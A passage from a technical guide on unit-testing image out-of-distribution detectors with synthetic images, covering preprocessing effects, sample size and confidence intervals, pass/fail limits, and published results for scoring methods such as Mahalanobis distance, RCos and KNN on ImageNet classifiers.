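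The number of distinct images can also overstate the effective sample size. Each image of uniform noise contains hundreds of thousands of random numbers, so no two images are identical. But they all have nearly the same average, contrast and grain, so a network may give them very similar features and scores. The detector can then accept or reject almost the whole set, as it does with black frames. A narrow spread of scores suggests that the effective sample size is small.

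Gaussian noise has seven levels of strength, with about 57 images each. If a detector accepts all images at one level and rejects the rest, its FPR will be about 14%. The 400 images give a good estimate of the FPR for this mixture of levels, but a less reliable one for noise strengths in general. With a correlation of 0.1 within each level, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 60 for the more general estimate. The overall FPR also doesn't show that the detector fails completely at one level, so it is worth reporting the FPR for each level. The same applies to the six stripe counts, where a complete failure at one count produces an FPR of about 17%.

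More files help when the images vary in many relevant ways. Shuffled photographs are a good example because each has its own mixture of colours. For simple patterns, choosing parameter values systematically is usually better than generating more random images.

### File format, resizing and cropping

The detector scores each test image after the file created by the script has been loaded, resized, cropped and normalised, and each of these steps can change the pattern. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave their test images the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet images, so the test images go through the same steps as ID photographs.

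JPEG discards detail that people hardly notice. It often stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, which removes much of the grain from coloured noise. A Rademacher image saved as JPEG no longer consists only of zeros and ones. Flat colours change very little, if at all. PNG keeps every value. A tester should use the format that the system will receive in practice and record the compression quality, because different quality settings produce slightly different noise.

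Resizing softens noise as well. Suppose a program shrinks an image from 448 by 448 to 224 by 224 pixels by averaging each block of four. A Rademacher channel can then have five values instead of two, and its standard deviation drops from 0.5 to 0.25, slightly less than that of uniform noise at full size. A file of 500 by 375 pixels may stay almost at its original size for a network that takes inputs of 384 by 384 but shrink noticeably for one with smaller inputs, so the two networks receive different grain from the same file. In the smooth tests, the patches shrink with the image, so σ = 40 in a large file may become σ = 20 at the network's input.

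Some researchers avoid this by generating images at the input size. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), for example, generates Gaussian noise at 224 by 224 pixels for ImageNet networks. This gives the tester exact control over the grain but skips the resizing that a real image would go through. Results from the two approaches are not directly comparable, even if both papers call their test "Gaussian noise".

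The range of values can cause a similar misunderstanding. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (2024) defines Rademacher noise with values of −1 and 1, not 0 and 1. The two definitions agree if the program normalises images by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.5. Many ImageNet networks use other constants, which turn 0 and 1 in the red channel into about −2.1 and 2.2. Feeding −1 and 1 directly into such a network would give the noise less than half the intended contrast.

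Cropping can remove the feature that a test is about. A common procedure scales the shorter side of an image to 256 pixels and cuts out the central square of 224 by 224. In a square or landscape image, this removes 16 of the 256 rows at the bottom, or 6.25% of the height, so a black strip covering the lowest 5% would disappear. In a landscape image of 500 by 375 pixels, the crop also removes about 17% of the width on each side. The middle stripe of a vertical tricolour then fills about half of the network's input instead of a third. The simplest safeguard is to save a few images after all preprocessing and look at them.

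### An example: frames with a black lower part

As an example of a test outside the published set, suppose a tester suspects that a detector accepts frames whose lower part is black, perhaps because a camera sometimes transmits only the upper rows. The tester varies the fraction of the image height that is black. To keep the upper part as simple as possible, the tester fills it with a single random colour, using the same 100 colours for every fraction.

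```
draw 100 random colours with a recorded seed

for each colour c, numbered i:
    for share in (0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75):
        image = 512 x 512 pixels, all set to c
        n = round(share * 512)
        set the lowest n rows of image to black
        save image as a PNG file
        record file name, i, c and share

save one completely black image
record it with share = 1

for a few images of each share:
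    apply the network's own resizing and cropping
    save the result and look at it
```

The script creates 401 files. The images with a black share of zero are ordinary monochrome images, and these serve as controls along with the single all-black image at the other end of the series. If the detector accepts the black image, we learn little from its accepting frames that are 75% black. But if it rejects both the monochrome images and the black one while accepting the frames in between, the combination of the two areas or the edge between them must be responsible. Turning the frames upside down would then show whether it matters that the black part is at the bottom.

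All images are square because the shape affects how much black remains after cropping. The common procedure described above reduces a black share of 25% to 21% in a square image but to 12% in a portrait image of 375 by 500 pixels, so using both shapes would produce test images with different black shares.

Each share has 100 images, one per colour, so one false acceptance changes the FPR for that share by one percentage point. The effective sample size is smaller than the total of 401 because the four versions of a colour are closely related. If the result is close to the pass mark, the tester can add more colours, but more copies of the existing ones would not help.

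Checking the test images for ID content takes a few minutes. A detector should reject an image of light blue above black, because two flat areas with a straight edge show neither water nor land. The image might still remind someone of a horizon at night, and ImageNet-1K includes seashores and lakeshores. A tester who has doubts should exclude such blues before looking at any scores.

The tester can run the test with the evaluation program that Bitterwolf and colleagues published. It accepts a CSV file with a header row, a column of image locations and an optional column of labels. Labeling each image with its black share keeps the groups apart.

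Putting a photograph in the upper part can bring back ID content, though it may seem more realistic. If the photograph shows a dog and its head is above the black area, the image is still ID, and a detector is right to accept it. If the dog is lying at the bottom of the picture, the black area hides it and the image may become OOD. The correct answer therefore depends on the individual photograph, and someone has to inspect every image at every share.

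Without this inspection, the results could show a trend that doesn't reflect how the detector handles black areas. Suppose an ID object is visible in 90 of 100 photographs when a quarter of the frame is black, but in only 40 when three quarters are black. A detector that judged every image correctly would have an apparent FPR of 90% in the first case and 40% in the second. The tester might wrongly conclude that the detector handles large black areas better.

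Photographs from NINCO would avoid this problem, but detectors already accept many of them without any black area, so the tester would have to compare each edited image with its original. A flat colour makes the first test easier to interpret.

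## Running the tests and deciding pass or fail

To run the unit tests, a tester needs a trained classifier, its training images, some ID images that played no part in training, and a folder of images for each test. The run has six steps:

1. Fit the scoring method on the training images. Most logit-based methods have nothing to fit.
2. Score the held-out ID images and set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them.
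3. Freeze the detector. From here on, the network, the preprocessing, the settings of the scoring method and the threshold stay the same.
4. Score the images of each unit test, keeping the tests apart.
5. Count the images in each test that score at or above the threshold, and divide by the number of images to get the FPR.
6. Report the FPR for every test, the number of failed tests and the aggregate score on photographs, along with the share of ID images that the detector accepts.

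The ID images in step 2 have to be new to the detector because training images tend to score higher. A threshold set on training images would be too strict. The detector would then accept fewer than 95% of new ID images, and its unit-test results would look better than they should.

With 1,000 held-out images, the share of new ID images that the detector accepts will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. With 50,000, the size of the ImageNet-1K validation set, it will usually be within about 0.2 points.

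Some scoring methods have settings that the tester must choose before step 3. Bitterwolf and colleagues mostly used the values each method's inventors had suggested, such as k = 1,000 for KNN. They fitted every method on the training set alone. KL-Matching, a logit-based method, originally used extra validation images, but they left these out so that no method had more data than the others.

A tester can repeat steps 2 to 6 with a second threshold. Krumpl and colleagues, for example, compare detectors at ID acceptance rates of 95% and 99%. The 99% threshold is lower, so the FPR stays the same or rises. A detector that passes a test at 99% therefore also passes it at 95%, but a detector that passes at 95% may fail at 99%.

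### The 10% rule

Bitterwolf and colleagues count a unit test as failed if the FPR is above 10%, or more than 40 of the 400 images. They suggest this limit, but users can choose another. They report the number of failures next to the aggregate score and expect a strong detector to have none. They keep the unit tests out of averages because an average could hide a failure and because the tests do not represent a varied collection of photographs.

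*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) uses the same 10% rule and gives the number of failed tests in one table, but it departs from this advice in its plots, which show the mean FPR over the unit tests. It plots the mean because the number of failures can take only 18 values, from 0 to 17, so many points would overlap.

The mean is easier to plot but harder to interpret. A detector that accepts every black image and rejects everything else has a mean of 5.9% over the 17 tests. A detector that accepts 5.9% of the images in each test has the same mean, but it would pass every test.

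The number of failures also doesn't reflect how high the FPR was on a failed test, since 11% and 100% each count as one failure. The tables in Bitterwolf and colleagues' paper therefore list the highest FPR next to the number of failures, followed by the result for each test.

### Two methods with nearly equal averages

ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. With the version pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the relative Mahalanobis distance has a mean FPR of 42.4% on NINCO, compared with 42.6% for RCos. Both have a mean AUROC of 91.8%, so a tester has little reason to prefer either one based on these numbers.

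The unit tests give a very different picture:

| Unit test | FPR with relative Mahalanobis | FPR with RCos |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% |
| White | 100% | 0% |
| Shades of grey | 100% | 0% |
| Rademacher noise | 41.0% | 0% |
| Smoothed shuffled pixels | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Primary tricolour | 9.8% | 0% |
| Monochrome | 1.5% | 0% |
| Horizontal stripes | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.5% | 0% |
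| Tricolour | 0.2% | 0% |
| The other seven tests | 0% | 0% |

The relative Mahalanobis distance fails five tests and accepts 1,468 of the 6,800 synthetic images in total. RCos fails no tests and accepts one image.

If the 17 tests counted as additional NINCO classes, the mean FPR of the relative Mahalanobis distance would even fall, from 42.4% to 38.0%.

Neither method is better on every class of photograph. The relative Mahalanobis distance accepts 68% of the gramophones and RCos accepts none, but RCos has the higher FPR on Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo, 78% against 39%. If the camera can produce blank frames, RCos is clearly safer, and its NINCO mean is only 0.2 percentage points worse.

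### Sampling error near the limit

The relative Mahalanobis distance passes the primary tricolour test with 39 false acceptances out of 400 images. It would have failed with 41, and another random set of 400 images from the same recipe could easily have produced that many. The tester therefore needs to know which underlying false acceptance rates are compatible with a count of 39.

A common way to calculate this range is the Wilson interval. For $x$ false acceptances among $n$ independent images, with $\hat p = x/n$, the interval is

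$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. With 39 false acceptances out of 400, the interval runs from 7.2% to 13.1%, so the true rate could be on either side of the limit. The smoothed shuffled pixels, with 52 false acceptances, have an interval from 10.1% to 16.7%, just above the limit.

With 400 independent images, the interval includes 10% for every count from 29 to 51. A tester can report counts in that range as borderline, 28 or fewer as a pass, and 52 or more as a fail. Compared with the published rule, this is stricter on detectors that barely pass and more lenient on those that barely fail.

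Settling a borderline result with more random images can take a very large sample. If the true rate were 9.75%, the tester would need about 55,000 images before the interval could be expected to exclude 10%. The primary tricolour test needs far fewer images because each of the three stripes has one of eight colours, which makes 512 combinations, or 1,024 with both orientations. The tester can generate all of them at a fixed image size and calculate the exact FPR. The results would also show which colours the detector accepts.

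The Wilson interval is valid only if the images are independent, so it does not apply to the 400 black frames, which amount to about one observation.

### The chance of a false alarm in 17 tests

A false alarm occurs when a test fails even though the detector's true rate for that kind of image is within the limit. If the true rate is 8%, a random set of 400 images will contain more than 40 false acceptances about 6% of the time.

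This chance grows with the number of tests. Black and white images involve no randomness, so 15 of the 17 tests can produce a false alarm. If the detector had a true rate of 8% on each of the 15, the chance of at least one failure would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^{15} \approx 62\%$$

A tester who sees one narrow failure among 17 results should therefore give it little weight, but this applies only to rates close to the limit. With a true rate of 5%, a single test has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, and repeated testing would not explain an FPR of 41% or 100%.

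A simple correction is to divide the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 17 tests, each test may have at most a 0.29% chance of a false alarm. With 400 images, a test then counts as failed only if there are at least 58 false acceptances, or 14.5%. The relative Mahalanobis distance on ConvNeXt-B would no longer fail the test with smoothed shuffled pixels, but its other four failures would remain.

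This correction suits a researcher who wants to claim that a detector has a weakness, but it is a poor rule for approving one because it makes passing easier. Even under the original rule, a detector with a true rate of 12% passes a test about one time in eight. Someone approving a detector should instead check that the upper end of the interval is below the limit.

The calculation of 62% assumes that chance errors are independent across tests. This is roughly true for the published images, since each test has its own random draws. But all the tests share one threshold, so if the held-out ID images happen to set it slightly too low, the FPR can rise in several tests at once. Tests that reuse the same random colours or photographs also tend to err in the same direction.

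Related tests can also fail for the same reason. Black and white frames are the two ends of the grey scale, so the three complete failures of the relative Mahalanobis distance may well have a single cause. Five failed tests do not necessarily mean five separate weaknesses, and a detector with two failures is not always better than one with three. The number of failures is a useful warning, but the tester still has to look at which tests failed.

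### Choosing another limit

The 10% limit treats all errors as equally serious. A tester who knows how often a kind of image occurs and what a false acceptance costs can calculate a more suitable limit. If the system receives $m$ such images per day, each false acceptance costs $c$, and the operator can tolerate a daily loss of $B$, the highest acceptable FPR is

$$\text{limit} = \frac{B}{m\,c}$$

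Suppose a loose cable on a factory line produces 50 frames of pure noise per day. If each frame the detector accepts leads to the loss of a €4 product and the operator can tolerate losing €20 per day, the detector can accept at most 20 / (50 × 4) = 10% of the noise frames. For a €40 product, the limit is 1%.

The number of test images must be large enough for the chosen limit. With no false acceptances among 400 independent images, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 0.95%, just low enough to support a limit of 1%. A single false acceptance raises it to 1.4%. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,840 independent images with no false acceptances.

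The choice of limit matters most for intermediate results. On ConvNeXt-B, the relative Mahalanobis distance fails seven tests at a limit of 1%, six at 5%, five at 10% and four at 20%. RCos fails none at any of these limits.

The formula can give a limit above 100% if an image type is very rare or errors on it do little harm. Any result on that image type is then acceptable to the operator, but a failure may still be worth investigating because the same weakness could affect more common images. The tester should write down the limit before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to raise it from 10% to 15% when a favoured detector scores 13%.

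### How a run goes wrong

Many mistakes produce plausible numbers instead of an error message. A common one is to set the threshold on images that were preprocessed differently from the test images. For example, a program might load the ID images with the wrong brightness range. The network would probably give them unusually low scores, which would lower the threshold and raise the FPR in many tests at once.

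A control folder can reveal this mistake. The tester takes 200 ID images that were not used to set the threshold, puts them next to the unit tests and scores them with the same program. The detector should accept about 190 of them. A count below 184 or above 196 would be unusual and would suggest that the two sets of images go through different steps.

Invalid scores can make a broken detector look perfect. Some programs standardise each image by subtracting its own mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A black frame has a standard deviation of zero, so the calculation can return "not a number" (NaN). In most programming languages, the comparison "NaN ≥ threshold" is false, so the program counts the frame as rejected and reports an FPR of 0%. Before counting, the tester should check that every image has a valid score.

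When many ID images have the same score as the threshold, it can be impossible to accept exactly 95% of them. This can happen with RCos if a program rounds the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues use RCos without a temperature, so with 1,000 classes its scores lie between 0.001 and about 0.0073. Rounding to three decimals leaves at most seven different scores. If 99% of the ID images then score at least 0.002 and 80% score at least 0.003, no threshold accepts exactly 95%.

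The Python library `detectors` handles this by choosing the first threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID images. It returns that threshold's actual acceptance rate, here 99%, and the FPR. A program could instead interpolate between the two neighbouring thresholds, but no threshold that a system could use would produce the resulting FPR. A reported acceptance rate well above 95% is a sign of ties, as is a large change in the FPR when the tester replaces "at or above the threshold" with "above the threshold".

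Tuning a detector on the unit tests makes the results useless as a check. The tester might try several values of k for KNN and keep the one with the fewest failures, or raise the threshold until all the tests pass. A raised threshold is easy to spot because the detector accepts fewer than 95% of the ID images. Other tuning shows up only on new images, as with the network that Hein and colleagues trained on smoothed noise. It therefore helps to hold out a few new patterns, such as checkerboards or pink noise, and score them only once, at the end.

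Reporting the AUROC without the FPR can hide a complete failure, as with the ten black frames in the first section. A high AUROC on photographs doesn't show that a detector will pass the unit tests either. On the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, ViM has the highest mean AUROC on NINCO of all eleven methods, at 92.5%, but it accepts every black, white and grey image. The maximum logit has a mean AUROC of only 87.6% but passes all 17 tests.

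Loading the wrong weights for a network can also distort the results. Most of the networks in Bitterwolf and colleagues' study come from timm, a public library of trained image classifiers, and the same model name may load different weights in different versions of the library. The tester should first check the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-1K, which should be 86.3% for the pretrained ConvNeXt-B.

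### The evaluation code and stored results

Bitterwolf and colleagues published their evaluation program. After downloading the images, the user enters two folder locations in a settings file and starts the program with options for the network, the dataset and the scoring method. The dataset option `NINCO_OOD_unit_tests` selects the 17 unit tests, and `NINCO` selects the photographs. A list of package versions helps the user load the same network weights as in the paper.

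A sensible first run is the example in the instructions, which evaluates MSP on the pretrained ViT-B-384. The mean FPR on NINCO should be 51.9%, and the unit tests should show no failures and a highest FPR of 4.2%. If the results differ noticeably, the tester should find the reason before evaluating a new detector.

The file `model_outputs/df.pkl` contains most of the paper's results, so a user can look up, for example, how a particular detector performs on a particular class without running a network or downloading any images. One of the five accompanying notebooks opens this file, and another shows how to analyse the results of a new run.

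The stored results apply only to the networks and settings in the paper. Someone who has retrained one of these networks on their own images needs to fit the scoring method again, set a new threshold and repeat the tests.

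## Which detectors fail which tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues presented the first results for all 17 tests at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. They ran the tests on 26 ImageNet-1K classifiers, each with eleven scoring methods, and also on CLIP used zero-shot. The first section described nine of these methods. The other two are KL-Matching, which compares an image's softmax probabilities with a typical pattern for each class, and ReAct, a version of the energy score that caps unusually large features before the final layer computes the logits. Pairing each classifier with each method gives 286 detectors and, over 17 tests, 4,862 FPRs, not counting those for CLIP.

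ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each fail several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, while cosine similarity and RCos fail several on only 7. All five methods use the features, so using features is not in itself a weakness. A tester with an unfamiliar network and a camera that sometimes produces blank frames would probably do better to start with cosine similarity than with ViM.

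The figure of 21 out of 26 describes this collection of classifiers and can't serve as the probability that a method will fail on a new one. Some of the 26 are the same network with and without pretraining, and the three weak methods have much in common. For example, the relative Mahalanobis distance starts from the same class distances as the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

### Opposite results on different classifiers

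Three of the pretrained classifiers show how far results can depart from the general pattern. BiT-m is a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K. EfficientNet-B7 is also convolutional, but its developers used "noisy student" training, in which one network labels many unlabelled photographs and a second learns from those labels under added noise. The third is the ViT-B-384 from the earlier sections. The table gives the number of failed tests out of 17.

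| Classifier | MSP | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-m, pretrained | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| EfficientNet-B7, noisy student | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| ViT-B-384, pretrained | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance removes 11 failures on BiT-m but adds 15 on EfficientNet-B7. A comparison on only one of these networks would therefore favor the wrong detector for the other.

Whether a detector fails the black test therefore depends on both the network and the method. Each combination has its own threshold, so the same score can lead to different decisions. Suppose two networks both give a black frame an MSP of 0.30. If the first is confident on nearly all ID images, its threshold might be 0.35, and the detector rejects the frame. If the second is less confident, its threshold might be 0.25, and the detector accepts the frame.

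On ViT-B-384, ViM fails only the white and grey tests. It would reject frames from a camera with its lens cap on but could accept completely overexposed ones. The Mahalanobis distance uses the same features and passes every test, so users can avoid the problem by changing only the scoring method.

### Passing every test with poor results on photographs

A detector can pass all 17 tests and still label most photographs of unfamiliar objects as in-distribution. The table compares the number of failed tests with the mean FPR on NINCO for six detectors in the audit.

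| Classifier | Method | Failed tests | Mean FPR on NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-384, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 0 | 27.5% |
| ViT-B-384, pretrained | ViM | 2 | 32.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | Relative Mahalanobis | 5 | 42.4% |
| ViT-B-384, pretrained | MSP | 0 | 51.9% |
| ViT-B-384, pretrained | KNN | 0 | 62.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L, zero-shot | MCM | 0 | 67.1% |

The best detector in the table and the three worst all pass every test. KNN accepts more than twice as many NINCO photographs as the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. A detector that scored images at random would accept about 95% of the photographs, because its threshold accepts 95% of all images. KNN and zero-shot CLIP do better than that, but neither would be much use for rejecting unfamiliar animals or food.

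These results make sense because the two tasks are so different. A photograph of a fur seal shows fur, flippers and a beach, all of which the network has seen in training, whereas an image of noise has almost nothing in common with the training images. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* treats the two as separate tasks, both of which a good detector should solve, and contrasts the results on NINCO with those on the synthetic images.

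One way to use both results is to discard the detectors that fail a relevant test and rank the rest by their FPR on photographs. On ViT-B-384, the detector with the lowest mean FPR fails no tests, so it still ranks first.

Whether a failure matters depends on the inputs a system can receive. If a system could never receive a white or grey frame, ViM on ViT-B-384 would be a far better choice than KNN, despite its two failures, because its mean FPR on NINCO is 30 percentage points lower. Rejecting every detector with a failure would rule out ViM and keep KNN.

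### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining on a larger collection usually improves the results on photographs. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, measured this on a range of more recent networks. For ConvNeXt-B, pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowers the FPR on NINCO from 71.4% to 40.5% with the maximum logit, from 70.1% to 51.6% with KNN and from 64.6% to 48.7% with the Mahalanobis distance. (Their figures for this network differ slightly from those in the 2023 audit. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, for instance, they report 40.2% instead of 42.4%, so a new result should be compared with one paper or the other.)

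Training on more photographs has a less consistent effect on the synthetic tests. With MSP, the ViT-B-384 without pretraining fails the test with shuffled photographs, while the pretrained version passes every test. But BiT-m, also pretrained, fails 11 tests with the same method. The noisy-student EfficientNet-B7, which was trained on many additional photographs, fails nearly every test with the Mahalanobis distance.

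Fine-tuning after pretraining can matter more. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* reran the tests on many versions of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The results below are for three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K with different amounts of augmentation (random changes to the training images). Each was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K at two learning rates, which control how much the weights change in each training step. The last two columns are for the Mahalanobis distance.

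| Augmentation in pretraining | Learning rate | Accuracy on ImageNet-1K | Mean AUROC on NINCO | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light 1 | 0.03 | 83.5% | 93.6% | 16 |
| Light 1 | 0.01 | 84.4% | 94.3% | 0 |
| Medium 1 | 0.03 | 83.9% | 93.4% | 14 |
| Medium 1 | 0.01 | 84.5% | 94.0% | 0 |
| Medium 2 | 0.03 | 83.9% | 93.4% | 14 |
| Medium 2 | 0.01 | 84.4% | 94.1% | 0 |

Within each pair, the architecture, pretrained network and scoring method are the same. The lower learning rate improves accuracy by less than one percentage point and AUROC on NINCO by 0.6 or 0.7 points, yet it removes all the failures. Nobody would guess from the accuracy or NINCO results that one version of the network accepts most kinds of noise and the other hardly any. The mean AUROC on the synthetic images does show the difference, at between 77.4% and 86.3% for the higher learning rate and 99.9% for the lower one.

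All six networks pass every test with the maximum logit as the detector. The higher learning rate therefore harms OOD detection only when the detector uses the Mahalanobis distance.

The study also applied the Mahalanobis distance to the three networks before fine-tuning. They failed 16, 14 and 17 tests, and their mean AUROC on the synthetic images was between 46.1% and 53.0%, about as good as guessing. The networks fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, 0.01, are the ones that pass, which is surprising because one might expect a lower rate to keep a network closer to its pretrained state and so preserve these failures. Three pretrained networks are too few to show that 0.01 is generally safe, but the results do show that a team should repeat the tests each time it fine-tunes its classifier.

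Müller and Hein's results on photographs also depend on the details of training. Their study includes four versions of ViT-B/16, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K but with different training recipes. With the Mahalanobis distance, their mean FPRs over five collections of photographs are 25.7%, 30.9%, 47.1% and 54.2%. The network with the 54.2% FPR is the most accurate of the four on ImageNet-1K, at 85.1%. The architecture, pretraining data and accuracy are therefore not enough to predict how well the detector will work.

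Pretraining can reverse the ranking of two methods. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares two versions of BEiTv2, a vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. In the version fine-tuned only on ImageNet-1K, the FPR on NINCO is 63.9% for the maximum logit and 50.6% for the Mahalanobis distance. In the version that also used ImageNet-21K, the FPR falls to 28.7% for the maximum logit but only to 47.5% for the Mahalanobis distance.

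### Fixed settings

The audit used the same settings for every network so that no method got special treatment, but a setting that suits one network may be a poor choice for another.

With $k = 1{,}000$, what KNN measures depends somewhat on the size of the class. ImageNet-1K has between 732 and 1,300 training images per class. For a photograph from a class with 732 images, at least 268 of the 1,000 neighbours must belong to other classes, even if the network has grouped the classes perfectly. For a class with 1,300 images, all the neighbours could belong to the right class.

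Lowering $k$ would not necessarily help. The distance to the 100th neighbour can't be greater than the distance to the 1,000th, so every image would score at least as high as before. That includes ID images, so the threshold would rise too. Whether more or fewer OOD images end up above it depends on which scores rise more. KNN's FPR of 62.7% on ViT-B-384 and its perfect record on the synthetic tests are both results for $k = 1{,}000$, and another value might change either.

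KNN's performance also depends on the network. On one of Müller and Hein's versions of ViT-B/16, the mean FPR over five collections of photographs is 54.3% with KNN and 25.7% with the Mahalanobis distance. On a larger vision transformer pretrained with SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns from images and captions, the two methods are nearly equal, at 28.7% and 28.8%. The ViT-B-384 result therefore does not show that KNN is a bad method for photographs in general.

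A tester using the Mahalanobis distance has to decide whether to first scale the feature vectors to length one, as KNN does, even though the method appears to have no settings. Müller and Hein call the version with this step Mahalanobis++. It scales the features before estimating the class means and covariance matrix, and scales each test image's features the same way.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* treats the amount of scaling as an adjustable setting, $\beta$, where 0 gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 1 gives Mahalanobis++. Neither value is better for every model. Moving from 0 to 1 lowers the FPR on NINCO from 47.5% to 36.4% for BEiTv2 with ImageNet-21K, but raises it from 40.5% to 48.1% for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

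### Newer networks

Müller and Hein, two of the three researchers behind the 2023 audit, also repeated the synthetic tests in a study of 44 networks, including several that are more accurate than any discussed so far. The main part of the paper gives failure counts for three of them. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance still shows its old weakness on these newer networks, failing 5 tests on ConvNeXtV2, 10 on SwinV2 (a vision transformer that processes an image in small windows) and 14 on a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP.

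Mahalanobis++ fails none of the tests on any of the three. This is the most encouraging result in the later work, because the method requires no retraining and only one extra line of code. It also usually improves results on photographs. On the base-size pretrained SwinV2, the FPR on NINCO falls from 58.2% to 31.3%, and on the corresponding ConvNeXtV2 it falls from 30.3% to 22.4%. The lowest FPR on NINCO in the study is 18.4%, from Mahalanobis++ on the large pretrained ConvNeXtV2, compared with 34.6% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the same network.

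The CLIP results are another reason to name the whole combination of model, training and detector, since "CLIP" alone could refer to a pass or a failure. Zero-shot CLIP with MCM passes every test, while a CLIP model trained further as a classifier fails 14 of them with the Mahalanobis distance.

However, Mahalanobis++ does worse than the ordinary version on three of the 44 networks, averaged over five collections of photographs. Two of these are vision transformers trained with the same recipe as the most successful network in the 2023 audit. On the base-size transformer, the FPR rises from 25.7% to 28.3%. If the ordinary version already passes all the tests on such a network, as it does on ViT-B-384, scaling the features fixes no failures and makes performance on photographs somewhat worse.

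The third exception is a ResNet-50, where scaling raises the mean FPR from 49.5% to 52.0%, but this does not hold for every ResNet-50. Müller and Hein also test one trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. There, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance has an FPR of 95.5%, no better than random scores, and Mahalanobis++ lowers it to 44.5%. *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on another variant of the Mahalanobis distance, reports that Mahalanobis++ lowers the FPR on a ResNet-50 from 83.9% to 45.1%, also averaged over five collections. The results most likely disagree because the networks have different trained weights.

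Researchers have also used the synthetic patterns outside ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues tested two classifiers trained on photographs from their sorting machine: ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and CCT, a compact transformer with convolutional layers. They took 16 of their 25 synthetic types from earlier work and added others that look more like the machine's images. Their overall comparison averages results across the synthetic images and three categories of photographs, and over three training runs. Averaging makes the ranking of methods more stable, but averaging over training runs can hide a detector that fails only after some of them.

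The list of types from earlier work also leaves out the shades of grey and the primary tricolour. The grey images are worth adding when comparing a new detector with the 2023 results, because ViM on ViT-B-384 and the relative Mahalanobis distance on ConvNeXt-B both fail on them but pass the test with random colours.

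## Finding the cause of a failed test

A failed test shows that a detector accepts a certain kind of image, but the fix depends on the cause. If the network classifies a striped image as a window shade with high confidence, a new distance formula may not help. One extra line of code may be enough to fix a detector that misjudges images with unusually short feature vectors.

A tester can look for the cause in six steps:

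1. Compare the failed test with the most similar test that the detector passes. A property that both kinds of image share cannot be the cause by itself.
2. List the classes that the network predicts for the accepted images. If most of them get the same class, the pattern probably resembles something in that class.
3. Measure the length of each feature vector and its distance to the nearest class mean, and compare both with the values for held-out ID images.
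4. Vary one property in small steps until the detector changes its decision.
5. Keep the network and change the scoring method. If another method rejects the images using the same features, the features contain enough information to do so.
6. Apply a fix, set a new threshold and rerun all the tests, including the photographs.

For the networks in the 2023 audit, the stored results are enough for steps 1 and 5. Steps 2 and 3 need one pass of the test images through the network, and only step 4 needs new images.

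### Grey images on ConvNeXt-B

With the Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained ConvNeXt-B accepts every grey image but only 2.8% of the monochrome ones. The table compares four scoring methods on this network, using results from Bitterwolf and colleagues.

| Unit test | Mahalanobis | ViM | MSP | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shades of grey | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
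| Monochrome | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Rademacher noise | 42.5% | 41.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal stripes | 0% | 0% | 13.5% | 0% |

Grey and monochrome images are both flat, so a lack of edges and texture cannot explain the difference. Brightness cannot explain it either. The detector accepts greys from nearly black to nearly white, so for almost any colour it rejects, it accepts a grey of the same brightness.

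The obvious remaining difference is colour. In a grey image, the red, green and blue channels are equal. In a monochrome image, the probability that all three random values lie within a distance $r$ of each other is

$$3r^2 - 2r^3$$

For $r = 0.1$, this is 2.8%, the same as the observed FPR. The detector may therefore accept all colours that are nearly grey and reject the rest. But the match could be a coincidence, and the 11 accepted images might share something else, such as a particular hue. Looking at those 11 images would be a quick first check.

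The next test should move from grey to colour in steps. For each random colour $c$, the tester calculates the grey $g$ with the same average value and generates the mixtures

$$c(t) = g + t\,(c - g), \qquad t = 0,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ \dots,\ 1$$

The average of the three channels stays the same throughout the series. If the hypothesis is correct, the detector should start rejecting images once the largest and smallest channels differ by more than about 0.1, whatever the hue.

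Rademacher noise does not fit this explanation, because its individual pixels have the strongest possible colours. Their grey average cannot explain the failure by itself, since uniform noise has the same average and the closely related relative Mahalanobis distance rejects all of it on this network. Until measurements show that the two failures are connected, the tester should treat the noise as a separate problem.

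The other scoring methods narrow down the cause. MSP rejects every grey image, so the network doesn't assign any of them a high probability for any class. Cosine similarity also rejects them all, so the direction of their feature vectors differs enough from the class means to reject them. The likely cause is therefore the length of the feature vector or the weighting by the inverse covariance, which the Mahalanobis distance uses and cosine similarity ignores.

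### How a distance can accept a blank image

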